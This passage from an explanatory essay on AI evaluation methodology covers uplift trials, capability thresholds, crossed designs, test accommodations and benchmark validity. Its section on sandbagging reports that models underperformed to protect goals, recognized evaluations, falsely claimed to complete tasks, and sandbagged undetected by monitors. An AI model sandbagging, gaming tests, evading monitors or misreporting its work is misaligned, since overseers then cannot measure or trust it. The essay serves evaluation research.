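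The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI help (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI help either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

### What nine completions can show

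With two more completions, the AI group would have finished ahead of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 completions. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

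A trial like this would therefore miss a doubling about 64% of the time. If someone had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely beforehand, learning only that the difference was not significant should lower the probability they give to a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

Intermediate steps provide more data because many more people reached them. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a few people who started well could put their group ahead at several steps. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI help was beneficial at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

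Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect in these conditions, but it does not establish that the models gave no help. An effect on single tasks also may not carry over to a whole sequence.

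### Physical skill as an obstacle or as part of the risk

Laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. These are auxiliary demands in a test of whether models give correct guidance, because novices who lack them could fail despite good advice. But if the test is of whether a model lets a novice do hazardous work, they are part of what is being tested, since anyone who attempted the work would need them. Hong and colleagues were testing the claim about novices, so the need for physical skill was not a flaw in their trial. A written test of the same claim would leave out part of what it was supposed to measure.

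Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that people needed to see the work done. But lack of physical skill was not the only obstacle. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, which manual skill could not have corrected. Some participants may also have asked for help badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, although heavier use did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could check. Giving the same models to experienced laboratory workers would help show how much of the failure came from the models' advice.

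The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because it supplied an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials. But it also limited participants to four hours of work a day and did not let them study the subject at home. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, because newer models, better tools and more practised users could all increase the effect.

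### GPT-5.5 and the incentive to fail

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Testers look for it by giving a model a reason to do badly and comparing its score with its score without that reason. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes asking a model harmless questions with and without a note that presents them as a dangerous-capability test. If the model does worse with the note, its low score is more likely to be sandbagging than inability.

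Similar tests have caught models misbehaving. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

Apollo found no sandbagging when it tested GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI reports that the model answered every question correctly in two versions of one test, with or without an incentive to fail. In another test, it scored 99.6% despite an incentive to score below 50%. But its reasoning showed clear signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples with the incentive, compared with none without it. In some of them, the model called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

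The result is good evidence of ability whether or not GPT-5.5 recognized that it was being tested, because a model can't get 99.6% of the answers right while sandbagging. It is weaker evidence of propensity, since GPT-5.5 might have answered honestly only because it recognized a test of honesty, and might still sandbag in a test that looked different.

The test awareness that the model expressed in writing can't be the whole explanation, though. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, accuracy in those samples would still be about 99.2%. The remaining possibility is that the model recognized the test without mentioning it.

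Sandbagging also requires some awareness, since a model has no reason to hide a dangerous ability unless it thinks someone is measuring it. The test becomes weaker if the model realizes that the tester is looking for sandbagging. A single figure for awareness can combine these two beliefs.

Models can also be wrong about what a test is for. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol entirely misjudged the purpose of one of Apollo's sandbagging tests in about 70% of samples. In another sandbagging test, Sol's accuracy did not drop when it had an incentive to answer incorrectly. Sol expressed awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but Apollo cautions that Sol may have been no less aware and only expressed it less. GPT-5.5's own system card gives Apollo's figure for that model as 22.1%, so rates from different rounds of testing are hard to compare.

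A model that answers correctly when it has an incentive to fail can still be dishonest in other situations. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

A low score would have been harder to interpret, because sandbagging can be hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from others, and further training that restored hidden performance sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model seemed able to do so without alerting monitors built to detect it.

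### How OpenAI rules a capability out

OpenAI's safety framework defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability, each of which requires safeguards. Its system card for GPT-5.5 calls the test results a lower bound, because different prompts, more training, longer runs or another harness might bring out more capability. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a threshold, but not that it is below one. OpenAI nevertheless placed GPT-5.5 below Critical in cybersecurity, partly because the model did not produce a working attack of the most serious kind against well-protected software.

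To make that failure more informative, OpenAI gave the model a large computing budget. It also gave AISI and CAISI, a US government body, versions of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests, so they could test for dangerous capabilities. For one biology test, it published both the original score and a score that counted refusals as successes. Even so, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that frequent refusals limited its analysis of one test, and scores on AISI's cyber tests were still rising at the largest computing budgets AISI tried.

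The result also depended on how OpenAI defined the threshold. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws in well-protected software but did not turn them into a complete attack, and OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was judging which leads to pursue. OpenAI's Critical level concerns what a model can do without human intervention, so this judgement is part of the target ability, and a model that lacks it does not reach the level. If the aim were to estimate what an expert could achieve with the model's help, judgement would be an auxiliary demand, because the expert could supply it.

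OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards, so less depended on ruling a capability out. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 was found to be below Critical, but this soon stopped being true of OpenAI's most capable model when the company classified Astra as Critical in September 2026.

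## Designing and reporting tests that separate ability from demand

Most of the disputes over language models began when one group reported that a model had failed a test and another attributed the failure to a task demand, before anyone had run the comparison that would show which explanation was right. Testers can plan many of these comparisons before they publish a score.

### A procedure

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems told as short stories, is a convenient example because Bean and colleagues use it to illustrate their own recommendations. A tester could proceed as follows:

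1. **State the claim.** GSM8K's makers wanted to probe models' "informal reasoning ability". The claim that a model can do a pupil's homework is different and needs different evidence.
2. **List what the task requires.** A model has to read the story, choose the operations, do the arithmetic and give the answer in a form the scorer accepts.
3. **Decide which requirements belong to the claim.** Arithmetic is auxiliary to a claim about reasoning, but not to a claim about homework. Reading is less clear, since GSM8K's makers attributed the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning.
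4. **Vary the other requirements.** The tester can reword the story, or accept 3 × (12 − 5) as well as 21.
5. **Test those requirements alone.** The model can do the same sums without a story, or copy a given answer into the required format.
6. **Check for shortcuts.** When other researchers wrote new problems like GSM8K's, models' scores dropped significantly, probably because the models had met the original problems in training.
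7. **Analyse the errors.** Choosing the wrong operation and multiplying incorrectly both score zero, but only the first is a failure of reasoning.
8. **Report the conditions.** These include the prompt, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rule.

The tester should complete the third step before seeing any results, because listing the auxiliary demands in advance makes it harder to invent a new one to excuse each failure.

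The GSM8K paper recognized arithmetic as a confound and gave its own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues propose building the aid into the benchmark, because otherwise one group will test with a calculator and another without, and their scores will differ for that reason alone. If the scorer evaluates expressions such as 3 × (12 − 5), no model has to do the final calculation.

Testing a requirement alone can miss part of its effect. A model may add correctly when it has nothing else to do, but make mistakes when it also has to follow a story. Removing the requirement from the full task avoids this problem, but may make the task easier in other ways. A crossed design helps separate these effects.

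### Crossing a demand with an aid

In a crossed design, the tester gives a model items with and without the suspected demand, and presents both kinds with and without an aid that should remove the demand. For example, half of the items in a reasoning test might require counting, and the aid might be a tool that counts.

| | Without the aid | With the aid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that need counting | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
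| Items that do not | 78% | 80% | 2 points |

The model scores 38 points lower on the items that need counting when it works without the aid, but only 5 points lower with it, so counting caused most of the loss. The remaining 5 points could come from chance, imperfect use of the tool or some other difference between the items.

The bottom row rules out two explanations that the top row leaves open, namely that the aid helped by giving the model more time to compute or by hinting at a strategy. Either effect should have raised scores on the other items as well. The model was still failing 22% of those items, so an aid that corrected half of all failures would have raised the score to 89%.

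Other results would point to other causes:

| Effect of the aid | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Large gain only on items that need counting | Counting was the main obstacle |
| Similar gains on both kinds of item | The aid gives general help |
| No gain on either | Counting was not the obstacle, or the model did not use the aid properly |
| Small gain only on items that need counting | Counting was one of several obstacles |

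The two kinds of item must require the same amount of the target ability. If the counting items also require harder reasoning, a tool that supplies part of the reasoning could produce the same pattern as one that only counts. The safest approach is to write two versions of each item that use the same rule and differ only in whether the solver has to count. For the letter-string puzzles, a tester could give GPT-4 the same code tool for ordinary and shuffled alphabets and have it write out its steps in every condition.

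A crossed design also needs more data than a simple comparison, because it measures a difference between two differences. With 100 separate items in each of the four cells, the 33-point difference between the gains would have a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 50 points. Using the same items with and without the aid usually narrows this interval.

### Extra time and other accommodations

Examiners of students with disabilities use the same logic. An accommodation is a change to a test or its conditions, such as extra time or large print, that removes an obstacle for students who need it. If it removes only an auxiliary demand, it should raise the scores of students who struggle with that demand and leave other students' scores unchanged. Researchers call this prediction the interaction hypothesis. They test it by comparing the accommodation's effect on two groups of students, rather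 than on two kinds of item.

*The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, a review by Sireci, Li and Scarpati for the US National Research Council, covers about 40 empirical studies of students who had disabilities or were still learning English. Most of the relevant studies did not support the strict hypothesis that accommodations help only the students they are meant for. Accommodations raised the scores of all groups, although the intended students generally gained more. In an earlier analysis described in the review, extra time raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations for students with disabilities and by 0.30 for other students.

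Sireci and colleagues therefore proposed the weaker hypothesis that the students an accommodation is meant for should gain more than other students. They argued that gains among other students need not make an accommodation unfair, because the ordinary time limit may be too strict for everyone. If a test is not meant to measure speed, the simplest remedy is to relax the limit for all students, as Massachusetts had done in its state tests.

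The weaker hypothesis is easier to satisfy for the wrong reasons, because low scorers have more room to improve. Suppose a hint gives every student the answers to half the questions they would have missed. A student who would have scored 40% rises to 70%, and one who would have scored 80% rises to 90%. The lower-scoring student gains three times as much, even though the hint removed no obstacle specific to that student.

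The same problem affects one of the studies that supported the strict hypothesis. Runyan gave a reading test to 31 college students and recorded their scores after 20 minutes and again when they had finished. Only the students with learning disabilities gained significantly from the extra time. But anyone who finished within 20 minutes could not improve, so the design partly explains why the other students did not gain significantly.

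Fuchs and colleagues compared several accommodations on a reading test taken by 181 children with learning disabilities and 184 without. Extra time and large print helped both groups about equally, while having the children read the passages aloud helped only those with learning disabilities. Reading aloud was also the only accommodation that the researchers gave to children individually, so the attention of an adult may have caused some of the gain.

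An accommodation can also stop a test from measuring the target ability. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for a US national test, cites Sireci's work as concluding that reading a reading test aloud is likely to change what it measures. Extra time may be appropriate if speed is not part of the target ability. In Kentucky, some students with intellectual disabilities who received accommodations scored higher than students without disabilities. The researchers who reported this result found it implausible, and one possible explanation is that the accommodations supplied some of the answers.

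More recent evidence also favours extra time. *Universal by Design*, by Ogut, Yin and colleagues, used detailed records from a digital US national test and found that students with disabilities who used extra time tended to do better. The study adjusted statistically for differences between students but did not assign extra time at random, so more motivated students may still have been more likely to use it.

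Teachers were poor judges of which students needed help, and recommended many more accommodations than the students' results justified. AI researchers who guess which demand holds a model back could easily make the same mistake, which is a good reason to test the demand separately.

### The same problems in a worse presentation

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, instead added demands to problems that models could already solve. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, uses a distinction from educational psychology between intrinsic load, which comes from a problem's difficulty, and extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. It changes one feature of the presentation at a time, using 200 basic problems for each feature and each of three kinds of task.

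The researchers tested five open models with between 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained several problems, and the model had to answer one of them. In one experiment, the researchers shuffled the statements within each problem or mixed the statements of different problems together. If the question was how much money Amy has left, facts about other people might then appear between "Amy has $3" and "Amy gives away $2". The table gives the average accuracy of the five models.

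| Task | In order | Shuffled within problems | Shuffled across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89.5% | 76.3% | 55.1% |
| Chains of events | 97.9% | 95.4% | 83.7% |
| Analogies | 49.7% | 29.0% | 18.5% |

In mathematics, accuracy fell by 34.4 percentage points, to 55.1%, when the researchers shuffled statements across problems, even though the prompt still contained the same statements. Anyone who saw only the lower score would seriously underestimate how well these models could solve the problems when the statements were in order.

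Which task had the largest drop in scores depends on the scale. In percentage points, scores fell the most on mathematics and the least on chains of events. In log odds, calculated from the averages in the table, they fell the most on chains of events (2.2), followed by mathematics (1.9) and analogies (1.5). This is another reason to publish the raw scores alongside any demand gap.

Only some of the extra demands reduced accuracy. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 88.3% without an extra demand, 88.5% with the added task of remembering three words, and 82.2% with the added task of counting keywords. Unrelated problems in the prompt reduced performance most when they resembled the target problem but followed a different rule, especially in the analogies.

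Some of the changes may have affected more than presentation. In one condition, the researchers replaced a stated fact with one the model had to infer from context, and accuracy on chains of events fell from 91.3% to 54.4%. Gupta and colleagues classify this as extraneous load because the answer stayed the same. But the extra inference requires reasoning, so in a test of reasoning it would count at least partly as difficulty. Shuffling is closer to a pure change of presentation, although a tester studying whether a model can work from disorganized notes would count sorting them as part of the ability.

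The effect extends to larger models and more realistic problems. Gupta and colleagues also asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. Adding irrelevant material lowered the average score from 74.4 to 47.5 on contracts and from 45.7 to 23.7 on papers, where 100 means a perfect match with the reference answer. Nobody has given people the same altered prompts, so the results do not show that models are more easily confused than people.

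### Evidence from inside the model

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model failed because a problem was hard or because it was badly presented. Gupta and colleagues therefore proposed an Extraneous Load Score, which they calculate from a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt. They took 30 measurements of that activity, such as its strength and how much it changed from layer to layer, and trained a small network on them to distinguish the harder presentation of a problem from the easier one.

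On new problems, the chance that the score ranked a harder presentation above an easier one ranged from about 70% when a fact was missing to almost 100% when there were more distracting problems or the statements were out of order. Guessing would give 50%. The score stayed fairly stable when only the problems' own difficulty increased. Harder analogies lowered accuracy by 56.6 points but moved the score toward less load by only about 6% of the usual difference between easy and hard presentations.

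These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. A shuffled prompt is a different text from an ordered one, so a model's internal activity will differ whether or not the shuffling causes its mistakes. The researchers trained the score to recognize the presentations they had labelled as harder. When they left one kind of change out of the training, the score's average success on that kind fell to 65%, and it did little better than guessing on three of the five kinds. Four pairs of examples raised the average to 85%. The score therefore seems to combine several separate signs of trouble rather than measure one general quantity called load.

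A better test of cause is to change the internal activity and see whether the answers improve. Gupta and colleagues tried this with two models by suppressing the activity associated with a high score. The average gain was 0.42 points on the 100-point scale, compared with a loss of 0.03 for a random change. This recovery was small, since irrelevant material had caused drops of more than 20 points, and the gains were uncertain in most individual settings.

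Evidence from inside a model is most useful when two explanations predict the same answers, as with the network whose memorized answers hid a working method for modular addition. When a model fails a badly formatted problem, researchers might find that it computed the right answer but lost it while writing the output. If changing one part of the network restores the answer, they have good evidence about where the failure occurs.

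Finding the right answer inside a model does not establish that the model can use it, because the researcher's decoding program may be computing part of the answer. Internal evidence also cannot establish whether a task requirement is part of the ability being tested. For example, a complete account of how a model counts would not settle whether counting is part of solving letter-string analogies.

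### Rating each item on general scales

Crossed designs test one suspected demand at a time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead rate every question on many scales at once in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). The scales have 18 written rubrics and cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and verbal comprehension, as well as knowledge of different subjects. GPT-4o does the rating. *Scales++* (2025), which uses these scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, describes the ratings as running from 0 to 5.

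Suppose a question about a drug dose is rated 4 for knowledge of natural science and 2 for quantitative reasoning. A model's earlier results show that it usually succeeds on questions up to level 3 in quantitative reasoning, but only up to level 2 in natural science. It will probably fail this question, likely because it lacks the scientific knowledge. Zhou and colleagues make such predictions with a separate program, which learns from a model's past results and the ratings of the questions. They report that the program can predict success on questions the model has never taken.

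Zhou and colleagues use "demand" more broadly than Hu and Frank do, to cover everything a question requires, including the ability the test is meant to measure. A high rating for quantitative reasoning therefore indicates difficulty in a mathematics test but an auxiliary demand in a history test. Zhou and colleagues do group some features separately as "extraneous", namely how long a task is, how unusual it is and how hard its answer is to guess. But even length can be part of the target ability, as in tests of long procedures.

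A benchmark's makers can use the ratings to find out whether their questions require something they did not intend to test. Zhou and colleagues found that benchmark questions often do. For example, a set of "reasoning" questions might require a lot of specialist knowledge. Bean and colleagues suggest rating GSM8K in a similar way to see how much of its difficulty comes from reading and how much from reasoning. Unlike factor analysis, the rating method can also describe one model without comparing it with many others.

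A rubric based on human abilities may miss demands specific to language models, such as those from splitting words into tokens. Successful predictions also do not prove that a particular demand causes failures. If questions that need more knowledge also tend to be longer, a program could predict failures from the knowledge ratings even though length caused them. A tester who suspects this could write long and short versions of the same questions.

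### Comparing benchmarks by topic and format

Researchers can also use a benchmark's scores to check whether its format affects results more than its subject does. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits with several methods. If the measurements are sound, scores for the same trait should agree across methods, and more closely than scores for different traits measured by the same method.

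*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. In an analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if they shared either a concept or an answer format, but sharing a format had about twice the effect. Whether a language model graded the answers was an especially strong predictor of agreement. When the researchers defined format by this distinction alone, sharing a concept no longer made two benchmarks agree more. However, existing benchmarks do not cover every combination of concept and format, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

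Some benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their results on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models. By contrast, Desai and colleagues found that results on a benchmark of excessive refusals tracked results on other benchmarks of excessive refusals more closely than results on any of the capability benchmarks they tested.

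The same study shows why reports should include prompts. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those of an earlier project, HELM, on ten benchmarks (correlation 0.74), but much less on four others where a model had to write an answer that exactly matched a label (0.25). HELM, unlike Desai and colleagues, had given models worked examples, which probably affected how well the models followed the format. The two projects had only three models in common, so these correlations are rough.

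Weak agreement does not always mean that a benchmark is bad, because two tests of "bias" may measure different things that can both reasonably be called bias. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general capability, which makes otherwise unrelated benchmarks agree. Their method is better at identifying benchmarks that need a closer look than at explaining what is wrong with them.

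### How many benchmarks meet these standards

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost every paper. Most benchmarks define what they measure, but far fewer provide the evidence needed to interpret a score.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the ability or behaviour they measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that they measure it | 53.4% |
| Compare results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
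| Include a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Even the first figure is too favorable, because almost half of the definitions were of concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways. The 53.4% includes papers whose authors only argued that their design captured what users want. The reviewers did not record how many benchmarks tested auxiliary demands separately, so the share that meets the standards described here is unknown. It is probably small, because a crossed design needs statistical comparisons that five in six benchmarks lack.

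The review covers papers from leading academic conferences between 2018 and 2024, and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its judgements are somewhat subjective. When a second person reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### A reporting checklist

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers publish a completed checklist and explain any item they skip, since few projects can run every control. Which items matter most depends on the claim, but all reports should state the claim, the requirements that count as part of it, the exact model and test conditions, and the uncertainty of the score.

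| | Claim that a model has or lacks an ability | Claim that one party is better than another | Claim that a model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary demands | Scores with and without each suspected demand, and on the demand alone | The effect of each demand on both parties | Results on a harmless task with the same demands |
| Instructions and aids | What each aid adds, and its effect on items that should not need it | Differences in instructions, practice, memory, time and tools | The strongest tools and prompts tried, and results from a version that refuses less |
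| Computing budget | Whether more computation raises the score | Whether the ranking changes with the budget | Scores at several budgets, and whether they are still rising |
| Misleading successes | Results on new items that defeat known shortcuts | Whether either party had seen the items | Signs that the model recognized the test |
| Scoring | Errors sorted by cause | The same scoring rule for both, checked for correct answers it rejects | Refusals, failures and cheating counted separately |
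| Uncertainty | Number of items and a confidence interval | A confidence interval for the difference | Number of runs, and the highest rate of harm they cannot rule out |
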